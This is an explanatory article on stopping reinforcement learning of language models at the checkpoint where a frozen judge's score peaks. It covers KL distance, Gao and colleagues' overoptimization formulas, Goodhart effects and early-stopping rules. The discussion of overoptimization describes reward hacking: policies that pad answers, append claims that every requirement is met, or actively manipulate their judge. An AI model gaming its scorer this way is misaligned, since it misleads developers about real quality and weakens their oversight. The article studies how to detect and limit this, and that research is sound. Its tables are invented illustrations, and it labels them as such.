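# Stopping reinforcement learning where a frozen judge's score peaks

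## Judges, checkpoints and distance from the starting model

In reinforcement learning with a judge, a second program scores a language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and it tends to keep rising after the responses have stopped getting better. A developer may therefore have another judge, which takes no part in the training, score saved versions of the model, and keep the version with the highest score. This is a sensible precaution, but the outside judge's mistakes can then affect which version is kept.

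A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model produces a response by drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different responses. The model's weights, a large set of numbers, determine the probabilities, and training changes the weights. The model being trained is called the policy. The initial policy is the model before reinforcement learning began, and a checkpoint is a copy of the policy's weights that the developer saves during training.

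In each training step of *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), the policy answers 64 questions, 32 times each. Another language model, the training judge, scores each answer against a list of weighted criteria. Training then makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the other 31 answers to the same question, and less likely if it scores below.

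Some training judges are language models with written instructions. Others are reward models, which learn to score responses from human choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the better of two responses and trained a model to give each response a score r. The difference between two scores predicts the choice. The probability that people prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), which is 73 percent when A scores one point higher.

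The developer wants responses with high target quality, Q, which is roughly how much careful human raters would approve of them. Neither kind of score is the same as Q. Bai and colleagues explain that the rigorous way to track it is to have people compare snapshots of the policy taken during training. Because this is slow and expensive, they also tried a cheaper method. They split their human comparisons into halves, trained one reward model on each half, then trained policies against one of the two and used the other only to score the results. The two scores agreed closely early in training but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the training judge giving the higher mean.

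The reward model that only scored the results is a frozen judge, meaning that its weights and any prompt are fixed and its scores never enter the reward. Bhattarai and colleagues also call their judge frozen, but theirs supplies the reward. Keeping the scores out of the reward is what matters, because fixed weights do not protect a judge that the policy is training against.

A run has three curves: the training judge's score, the frozen judge's score, and Q, which both scores should follow but which usually nobody can see. The developer uses the training judge's score to check whether the optimization is working. The frozen judge's score is a second opinion from a scorer that the policy has had no direct chance to fit. The frozen judge can be wrong too, either because it has a lasting bias of its own or because it shares mistakes with the training judge. Bai and colleagues call their split-half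 experiments inconclusive for the second reason.

Some researchers supply the missing curve by defining target quality as the frozen judge's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of humans. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller judges, then scored the policies trained against those judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, gave the same role to gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight language model. This makes for clean experiments, but it removes the developer's actual problem, which is that a real frozen judge is another imperfect scorer.

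### How far the policy has moved

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since the settings of a run can make each step large or small. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities that the current policy π and the initial policy π₀ give to the same responses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, does this for one prompt:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

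The sum runs over every possible response y, and using natural logarithms gives the result in nats. The value is never negative, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. Averaging it over many prompts gives a single figure for a checkpoint.

Suppose a prompt allowed only two responses. The initial policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The KL distance is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

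Real prompts allow endlessly many responses, so nobody can compute the sum exactly. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to draw responses from the current policy, subtract each response's log-probability under the starting model from its log-probability under the policy, and average the differences. This estimate is right on average but noisy. In the two-response example, about nine draws in ten contribute 0.59 and the rest contribute −1.61, so an unlucky small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true distance is never negative.

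In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) proposed a fix that has become popular. Each draw contributes (r − 1) − log r, where r = π₀(y)/π(y), which is never negative and has the same average. The two contributions in the example become 0.14 and 2.39. Schulman found that, for two bell curves that nearly coincided, this cut the spread of single draws from 20 times the true value to 1.4 times. When the curves were further apart, the spread fell only from 2 times the true value to 1.7 times.

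Schulman's estimator does less well on language models. Amini and colleagues measured how far a small model had moved after training to write positive film reviews. Over 512 prompts with one response each, the plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's version gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The larger spread came from responses that the initial policy had favoured and the trained one almost never wrote, because r is enormous when one appears. Their own estimator, which computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token, reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. An error of 0.16 in 6.76 is about 2 percent, so even the plain average seems good enough for placing a checkpoint on a plot, given a few hundred prompts.

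The responses have to come from the checkpoint in question, so a developer can't reuse responses from an earlier checkpoint. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that with tokens from any other source, the Schulman formula no longer estimates either model's KL divergence from the other.

Researchers often plot judge scores against KL distance, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) does for a validation reward model. Results from Gao and colleagues give some support for this practice. In their runs, KL distance rose steadily throughout training, and policies of two different sizes reached their best gold-standard score at almost the same distance.

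Others use the square root, d = √KL, and Bai and colleagues explain why. Close to the initial policy, KL grows with the square of the change in the policy, so doubling a small change roughly quadruples the KL. Reward grows in proportion to the change itself, because the initial policy has not yet been optimized for that reward and is unlikely to be at a maximum. Reward should therefore rise linearly with d, and in their experiments it roughly did for much of training. Gao and colleagues adopted d for the curves they fitted to their own runs.

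KL distance doesn't measure whether a change matters. If the initial policy picks uniformly at random from eight equally good greetings and training makes it always use the same one, the distance grows by log 8, or about 2.1 nats, though nobody is better or worse off. If one prompt in a hundred asks about the dose of a medicine, and training makes the policy always give a dangerous answer that it initially gave half the time, the distance on those prompts is log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Averaged over all prompts, that is only 0.007 nats.

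Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms and advise against using KL distance to compare different methods of optimization. Their example is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Its KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 6 nats for a thousand responses. Reinforcement learning took far more KL distance both to improve the gold-standard score and to degrade it. KL distance is much more reliable for comparisons within a single run or among runs with the same recipe.

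### New prompts with the old judge

A training score can overstate a policy's quality because of overfitting or overoptimization. An overfitted policy has learned peculiarities of its training prompts and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized policy has kept raising a proxy score past the point where target quality starts to fall. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, distinguishes the two by what the scores measure. An overfitted model does badly at the same task on different data, whereas an overoptimized model has really improved at the proxy, which was never quite the right task.

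The standard test for overfitting is to hold back some prompts and score the policy on them. This test can't detect overoptimization if the same judge scores both sets of prompts. If a judge gives an extra point to any response that ends by declaring that it meets every requirement, the policy can learn to add the declaration. Scores then rise by a point on both the training prompts and the held-out prompts, because the judge rewards the declaration on any prompt. The gap between the two sets of scores stays at zero, even though the responses are no better than before.

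In a training run by Bhattarai and colleagues, the policy's score on held-out questions rose from 26.1 to 71.7 percent of the available points, and its validation score kept pace with its training score throughout. They reasonably take this as evidence that the gains were not confined to the training prompts, but concede that it does not rule out tricks specific to the judge, because the same judge produced both scores. Tests with answer keys give better evidence of real improvement, and accuracy on GPQA Main, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 25 to 34 percent. However, this was a single run, and a nine-point gain on an exam does not confirm that the 45-point gain in the judge's score reflects real improvement.

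Liu and colleagues scored checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts with both the training judge and the gold-standard judge. When the training judge was a model that scores without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached 9, the top of its scale, on these prompts. The gold-standard judge's scores for policies from the same runs rose for a while and then collapsed. A developer who had only the training judge's scores would have seen no sign of the collapse.

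Researchers use the terms "overfitting" and "overoptimization" loosely. Bai and colleagues describe the gap between their two reward models as overfitting, but under Lambert's distinction it would be overoptimization. The terms overlap because, as Gao and colleagues point out, overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite set of examples.

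### One run, six checkpoints

The run below is invented. Both judges score on a scale from 0 to 10, and the figures are means over the same 500 new prompts. Both judges give the initial policy 5.0.

| Checkpoint | KL distance (nats) | d | Training judge | Frozen judge | Peak rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.0 | |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 7.1 | 6.3 | |
| **4** | **16** | **4** | **7.6** | **6.4** | **chosen** |
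| 5 | 25 | 5 | 8.0 | 6.1 | |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 8.3 | 5.5 | |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

The training judge's score is highest at checkpoint 6. The frozen judge's mean score is highest at checkpoint 4, at a KL distance of 16 nats, so this is the frozen-judge peak and the peak rule keeps that copy. Q has no column because nobody measures it at every checkpoint in an ordinary run. It might be highest at checkpoint 3 or 2. If the developer announces 6.4 as the quality of the finished model, that figure comes from the same judge used to choose the checkpoint. A reporting judge, which is used for neither training nor choosing the checkpoint, provides an independent figure.

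A developer can act on such a table in two ways. With early stopping, the developer scores each checkpoint as it appears. When the frozen judge's mean drops to 6.1 at checkpoint 5, the developer ends the run before checkpoint 6 and goes back to the saved copy of checkpoint 4. With checkpoint selection, the developer completes the planned training and then picks from all six checkpoints. A penalty on KL distance, which many training recipes subtract from the reward, can have a similar effect to early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold-standard score level off sooner without improving the score at any given distance, though they suspect that this depends on the settings.

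Stopping early saves money. Liu and colleagues' longest runs went to 1,200 steps and took about 120 hours on 32 graphics processors, with another 32 to run the judge when it was a reasoning model. But a developer who stops early has to guess that the score has already peaked. If the score had recovered to 6.8 at checkpoint 6 after the dip at checkpoint 5, early stopping would still have delivered checkpoint 4, and the developer would not have known about the recovery.

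## Why the frozen judge's score rises and then falls

The figures in the table above are invented, but the rise and fall follow a pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. Researchers had often seen overoptimization, but few had measured it carefully because human comparisons are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of the humans, which let them cheaply score a policy at many stages of its training.

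### The gold-standard experiment

The gold-standard judge came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on training language models to follow instructions. The researchers compared 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and always marked the response with the higher gold-standard score as the winner. They held back 10 percent of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller judges with 3 million to 3 billion weights. Each became the training judge for a policy with 1.2 billion weights.

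They optimized against the training judges using best-of-n sampling and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Afterwards they shifted all the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold-standard scores to a variance of one.

As optimization went on, the training judge's mean score kept rising, while the mean gold-standard score rose and then fell. These curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small training judge with ten responses gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold-standard score of 0.48. With a hundred responses, it gave its highest score to a description of a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high as the sponge but which had a gold-standard score of −0.34.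 With 30,000, it gave its highest score to an answer about potholes, which had a gold-standard score of 0.55.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that a short formula described the gold-standard score R for each method, where d is the square root of the KL distance:

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

The numbers α and β come from fitting the formula to the data. Roughly, α is the gain per unit of distance before any penalty for going too far, and β is the strength of that penalty. The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, so the best evidence for them is that they predicted new data. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats), and it still held when they later tested up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope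 at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the initial policy. They kept it because a version without this flaw extrapolated much worse.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d* = e^(α/β − 1), with height βd*.

For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β).

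(A caption in the paper's appendix gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 in a reinforcement learning run. The score peaks at 0.4 × 4.48 ≈ 1.79 when d* = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, a KL distance of about 20 nats. It falls back to zero at d = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2, or about 148 nats. Beyond that point the policy is worse than it was before training.

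The location of the peak is very sensitive to β:

| β (with α = 1) | d* | KL distance at the peak (nats) | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.4 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 | 10.31 | 106.3 | 3.09 |

*Illustrative values, calculated from the reinforcement learning formula.*

A developer who estimates β slightly wrong from the first part of a run could therefore misplace the peak by a factor of five in KL distance. However, the peak is broad. At d = c·d*, the formula gives c(1 − log c) times the peak score, which is about 97 percent when d is a quarter too small or too large. In the example with β = 0.4, every checkpoint between 11 and 31 nats is within 4 percent of the best score. Larger errors reduce the score more when they overshoot the peak. Stopping at half of d* still gives 85 percent of the peak score, but continuing to twice d* gives only 61 percent.

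### Why more training makes the responses worse

The training judge's score unsurprisingly ends up exaggerating the policy's quality, but the fall in quality needs explaining. Gao and colleagues approach this with a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which classifies the effects of Goodhart's law as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose that a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow bell curves. A response with a high score probably owes some of it to a lucky error. On average, the share of an extra point of score that reflects real quality is

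Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores four points above average is only two points better on average. Under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality, so noise of this kind can open a gap between the two curves but can't make the gold-standard score fall. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fall means that the errors have some other distribution or that there is another cause.

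The researchers think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the policy towards responses unlike any the judge learned from. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train the judge. The judge learns that length is good, which is true of ordinary answers. The policy then learns to write answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and the judge's score continues to rise even though the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

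Bai and colleagues had a similar problem with many of their earlier policies, which gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. When they scored a policy separately on harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, its harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the range in the judge's training data, while its helpfulness scores were well inside the range. They concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and probably under-optimized for helpfulness. A single run can therefore be past the peak on some prompts and short of it on others, and the mean score peaks somewhere in between.

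In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their curves. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the judge. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas may stop holding for models that can.

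They also use the taxonomy to explain the two fitted numbers, α and β. The training judge's own score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they read the difference between its slope and α as regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. This is plausible, but none of their experiments separated the two effects. The first author posted about the paper on a forum as leogao, and one reader there doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly. The reply conceded that only some of the regressional part can be cleanly separated, and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

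### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of α for training judges of every size, while β fell smoothly as the judges grew. By the formula, a lower β means a later and higher peak, as in the table above.

The amount of training data matters too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold-standard score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. Above the 2,000 threshold, more data improved gold-standard scores and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

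*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the quality of responses as a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and is willing to move the policy K nats from where it started. Both K and M limit the possible gain. Moving K nats is about as powerful as choosing the best of e^K random responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 log n) above average, so K limits the gain to about σ√(2K). M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer has learned nothing about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however far the policy moves. The KL distance worth moving therefore grows only with the logarithm of M.

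This model explains why quality stops improving, but not why it falls. The judge scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so a response about which the comparisons provide no information gets an average score. Optimizing harder against such a judge eventually stops helping but does no harm. For quality to fall, the judge has to give high scores to responses without good grounds, which is what extremal Goodhart describes.

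To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold-standard judge with 70 billion weights and trained judges of up to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold-standard gain rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and this explained 99 percent of the variation for the smallest judge. Log M fit that judge's results almost equally well, so the data support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 percent. They used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, and left training actual policies to future work.

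The size of the policy hardly changed where the peak fell. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights and found almost the same gap between the training judge's score and the gold-standard score, although a larger policy might be expected to find the judge's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less. This evidence is limited because it covers only two models, both small and weak by today's standards.

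Developers can also move the peak by collecting fresh human comparisons during the run and training a new judge on them, as Bai and colleagues did roughly every week. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if a run of total distance d is divided into k equal stages, each with a new judge:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The same calculation now puts the peak at d* = k·e^(α/β − 1), so with k stages the peak is k times as far out and k times as high as with one. In the example, one new judge halfway through would raise the best score from 1.79 to 3.59. This assumes that every new judge is as good as the first and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues say the result must fail once the stages become short enough.

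### Whether a KL penalty is the same as stopping early

The KL penalty made the gold-standard score level off sooner without improving it at any given distance, and Gao and colleagues described this as equivalent to early stopping. A reader in the forum discussion asked whether they had quantified the equivalence. They had not, but they replied that the gold-standard curves in the plot overlap, so early stopping alone could reach any point that the penalized runs reached. They added that the result was sensitive to the training settings and that they had less confidence in it than in their other results. They also had no data on whether a penalized policy and an early-stopped policy at the same distance resemble each other.

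Another reader noticed that, at the same KL distance, the penalized policies got higher scores from the training judge than the unpenalized ones did, though their gold-standard scores were the same. The two methods therefore seem to produce different policies that happen to get equal gold-standard scores. leogao had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to cover the same distance and that something odd happens in the extra steps. The team left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments because it widened the gap between the two scores.

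"Equivalent" is therefore too strong a word for a developer's purposes. A developer who uses a penalty also has to choose its strength, which is the same problem as choosing where to stop.

### Two judges trained on the same kind of data

The split-half experiment by Bai and colleagues is closer to what a developer can do in practice, because neither reward model is treated as the ground truth. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights, and scored each one throughout training with held-out reward models of the same seven sizes. Every policy trained against a 52-billion-weight judge in one set of runs and against a judge of its own size in the other.

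The two scores eventually diverged in every run, but larger judges were more robust, as Gao and colleagues also found later. Policies trained against small judges ended up with low scores from the largest held-out model.

A gap between the training score and the held-out score is weaker evidence than a fall in the held-out score. Regressional Goodhart alone can make the held-out score lag behind while it is still rising. By the formulas above, the gap opens well before the peak, so a developer who stopped as soon as the scores diverged could miss real improvement. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a training score that grew by exactly 1 for each unit of d would be 4.48 at the peak, where the gold-standard score is 1.79.

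### More recent curves

The clearest recent example of a peak is in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies to satisfy lists of criteria, with the small model gpt-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training, graded the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the main policy peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer to the science questions reached the length limit.

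Yang and colleagues also tried leaving out a random part of each list of criteria at every training step. This slowed the decline. It barely changed the peak on the medical questions, where the best checkpoint scored 31.2 percent without the method and 31.5 percent with half of the criteria left out. A developer who planned to keep the best checkpoint anyway would have gained almost nothing on those questions. On the science questions, the peak rose from 67.5 to 69.8 percent.

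These curves run against training steps and not KL distance. So do those of Liu and colleagues, who reproduced the rise and fall with training judges that don't reason before scoring. Studies that do plot a score against KL distance are less conclusive:

- *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* has the setup closest to a frozen judge, with a different reward model scoring 1,000 held-out prompts. It reports no fall. The run may have been too short to reach a peak. It is also possible that the validation model missed one, since it and the training judges were all built on Llama 3.1 8B and could have weaknesses in common.
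- Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, plot scores on held-out prompts for runs with different KL penalties. Their curves go up and down, which they put down to noise. Since the scores come from the reward model used in training, the plot could not have revealed overoptimization in any case.
- *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model trained on legal questions and measures its accuracy directly. Accuracy fell from 50 to 44 to 33 percent over three early checkpoints as KL distance and the training reward rose. There were only 84 questions, and the first checkpoint came at step 15, so an earlier rise could have gone unseen. The eventual damage is not in doubt. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 the other way round.

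The pattern also occurs outside reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work showing that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n sampling. It also describes similar deterioration at high KL distances in methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

The peak is therefore common, but a developer can't count on seeing it in every run. The specific formula for reinforcement learning has much less support than the general shape. It comes from one family of models and one kind of task, though Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves on a second task.

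### When the frozen judge is not the truth

The gold-standard peak is the true peak only because Gao and colleagues defined target quality as the gold-standard score. A developer's frozen judge doesn't define target quality, so the peak in its score need not be the true peak.

The forum discussion lists three ways a judge can go wrong. It may be less reliable on unfamiliar responses, it may have learned its training data imperfectly, and that data may not reflect what people really want. The gold-standard experiment measures the damage from the first two problems in the training judge, but not from the third, which the forum post suggests may be most of the difficulty. A real frozen judge can also have all three problems.

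The frozen judge's mean score is Q + B, where Q is target quality and B is the judge's bias. If B is the same at every checkpoint, it shifts the whole curve up or down without moving the peak. Yang and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a fixed bias can't make one judge's score fall while the other's rises. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover a judge whose errors change as the policy changes.

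Suppose that Q = d(1 − 0.4 log d), as in the earlier example, and that the frozen judge's bias grows in proportion to the distance d, perhaps because this judge shares some of the training judge's bias toward long answers. The frozen judge's score is then d(1 + b − 0.4 log d), where b is the bias added per unit of d.

| Bias per unit of d | KL distance at the frozen-judge peak (nats) | Frozen judge's score there | Target quality there |
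|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 12.2 | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 33.1 | 2.30 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 54.6 | 2.96 | 1.48 |
| 0.4 | 148.4 | 4.87 | 0.00 |

*Invented biases, for illustration only.*

A small bias does little harm to the choice of checkpoint, because the peak is broad. With a bias of 0.1, the developer loses only 4 percent of the available quality, but the reported score overstates the quality by a third. With a bias of 0.4, the checkpoint the frozen judge scores highest is no better than the initial policy. The frozen judge's score rises, peaks and falls in every row, following the same formula with a different α, so the developer cannot tell from its shape which row applies.

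## Rules for stopping at the peak

Even with an unbiased frozen judge, a developer has to find the peak from a limited number of noisy scores. The four main ways to do this are to finish the run and keep the highest-scoring checkpoint, stop after several declines in a row, fit a curve and stop at its predicted maximum, or stop at a KL distance that worked in earlier runs.

### Choosing after the run

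The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, fix the frozen judge, a set of held-out prompts and the number of training steps between checkpoints.
2. Train for the full planned length and save every checkpoint.
3. Generate responses to the same prompts from each checkpoint, and average the frozen judge's scores.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the highest average.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) says that developers commonly choose a checkpoint by its total reward or its performance on a held-out set, and warns that both can mislead. Completing the run takes more compute than stopping early, but it lets the developer see any late recovery in the score.

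The developer can still miss an early peak if the checkpoints are too far apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on human comparisons. Runs with loose limits on KL distance did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse. A developer who saved the first checkpoint halfway through such a run would have missed the best model.

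### Stopping after repeated declines

To avoid paying for the later training, a developer can score each checkpoint as it appears and stop after k declines in a row:

```
best_score = frozen judge's mean for the initial policy
best_copy  = initial policy
previous   = best_score
declines   = 0

repeat until the planned end of the run:
    train to the next checkpoint
    score = frozen judge's mean on the fixed prompts
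    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_copy  = this checkpoint
    if score < previous:
        declines = declines + 1
    else:
        declines = 0
    previous = score
    if declines == k:
        stop training

return best_copy
```

In the invented run with six checkpoints, training ends at checkpoint 5 with k = 1 and at checkpoint 6 with k = 2, but the developer gets checkpoint 4 either way. If the score had recovered at checkpoint 6, the developer would have seen it only with k = 2.

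A similar rule, called patience, stops training after a set number of checkpoints without a new best score. The two rules can give different results when scores fluctuate. Suppose the scores after a peak of 6.4 are 6.1, 6.2, 6.0, 6.1 and 5.9. They never fall twice in a row, so training continues under the rule with k = 2. With a patience of three, training stops at the third checkpoint after the peak, where the score is 6.0.

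These rules come from ordinary supervised training, where textbooks show the error on held-out data falling smoothly and then rising. *Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) shows a real curve with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The error was lowest at epoch 205. Stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have given an error only about 1 percent higher, in about a seventh of the time needed to reach epoch 400.

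Prechelt compared three families of stopping criteria:

- **Generalization loss (GL):** stop when the held-out error is more than a chosen percentage above its lowest value so far.
- **Successive increases (UP):** stop when the held-out error has risen in s successive strips of five epochs. This is the rule in the pseudocode, with errors in place of scores.
- **Loss relative to progress (PQ):** divide the generalization loss by a measure of how fast the training error is still falling, and stop when the ratio passes a threshold. The idea is that a network that is still learning quickly may recover from a setback.

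The developer keeps the weights with the lowest held-out error, whichever criterion ends the training. In Prechelt's 1,296 training runs, the slowest criteria gave about 4 percent lower test error than the fastest but took about four times as long. The fastest found the best available result in about 60 percent of runs, and the slowest in about 80 percent. Prechelt recommends a fast criterion unless a gain of a few percent is worth a large increase in training time. He used small networks and small datasets, so the exact figures will not apply to language models.

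Two of the criteria also need care when the held-out measure is a judge's score. A percentage fall depends on where the scale starts. In the invented run, the drop from 6.4 to 6.1 is about 5 percent, but it becomes 21 percent if the developer shifts the scores so that the initial policy gets zero. Using an absolute drop avoids this problem. The PQ criterion has a more serious problem, because it makes stopping less likely while training is going well. The training judge's score keeps rising during overoptimization, so a PQ rule based on it could keep a run going when it should end.

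### Why the peak is hard to locate

The breadth of the peak, which limits the harm from missing it, also makes it hard to find. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, the slope changes at a rate of −β/d* at the peak, so a checkpoint that misses it by a distance δ scores lower by about

βδ² / (2d*).

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the loss is about 0.045δ², so every checkpoint from roughly 12 to 31 nats scores within about 0.05 of the peak.

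The frozen judge's mean score also has a standard error, the typical random error from using a limited number of prompts and responses. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, a mean over 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, which is too large to distinguish the checkpoints in that range.

Checkpoints are easier to compare when they are all scored on the same prompts, because a hard prompt then lowers every checkpoint's score. The table below assumes that the difference between two checkpoints' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1. It gives the number of prompts needed for a checkpoint's shortfall from the peak to equal two standard errors.

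| KL distance (nats) | d | Shortfall from the peak | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.111 | about 320 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.011 | about 35,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.012 | about 30,000 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.093 | about 460 |
| 49 | 7 | 0.241 | about 70 |

*Calculated from the formula with α = 1 and β = 0.4, for illustration only.*

A few hundred prompts are enough to rule out the checkpoints at 9 and 49 nats. Finding the best checkpoint between them would take tens of thousands of prompts and would hardly be worthwhile, since the one at 25 nats scores less than 1 percent below the best. The location of a measured peak is therefore much less certain than its height, and a developer who wants to stop slightly before the peak can do so with little loss in score.

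Noise on a flat stretch can also end a run by accident. If several checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, every ordering of their scores is equally likely. A rule that stops after k drops in a row is triggered when k + 1 scores are in falling order. The chance of that is 1/(k + 1)!, which is 1/2 for k = 1, 1/6 for k = 2 and 1/24 for k = 3. A patience of T ends the run when none of the next T scores beats the first, which has a chance of 1/(T + 1), or 1/4 for T = 3. A developer who uses patience therefore needs T to be larger than k for the same protection. An accidental stop does little harm near the peak but could lose a lot of improvement if it happens on a plateau partway up.

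### Predicting the peak from a curve or from earlier runs

Fitting a curve uses all the scores together, so an error in one of them should matter less. With Gao and colleagues' formula, the procedure is:

1. For each checkpoint, measure d and the gain R in the frozen judge's score over the initial policy.
2. Plot R/d against log d. If the formula holds, the points lie on a straight line with intercept α and slope −β.
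3. Calculate the predicted peak, d* = e^(α/β − 1).
4. Continue training to that distance, refitting the line as new scores arrive.

Predicting the peak is again difficult because its location is so sensitive to β. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4, and the developer has checkpoints only at d = 1 and d = 2. Their true gains are 1.00 and 1.45, and a line through them correctly puts the peak at 20 nats. If the second score is 0.05 too high, the predicted peak moves to 33 nats, which does little harm. If the first score is also 0.05 too low, the predicted peak moves to 91 nats, where the true gain is only 0.93, about half of the best.

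More checkpoints would reduce this error, but the formula is least reliable for the earliest ones. Curve fitting is safer once the scores have started to fall, because the developer is then smoothing a peak that the run has already passed. At that point, a parabola through the nearby checkpoints may work as well as the formula.

To set a KL limit, the developer finds the KL distance at which the frozen judge's score peaked in each of several completed runs, chooses a typical value, and stops the next run at that distance. The new run needs no judge scores. The developer could probably keep the same limit after changing the strength of the KL penalty, which made no difference to the gold-standard score at a given distance in the runs by Gao and colleagues.

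A stopping rule that works with one algorithm may not work with another. PPO restrains each update, which also slows the policy's movement away from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

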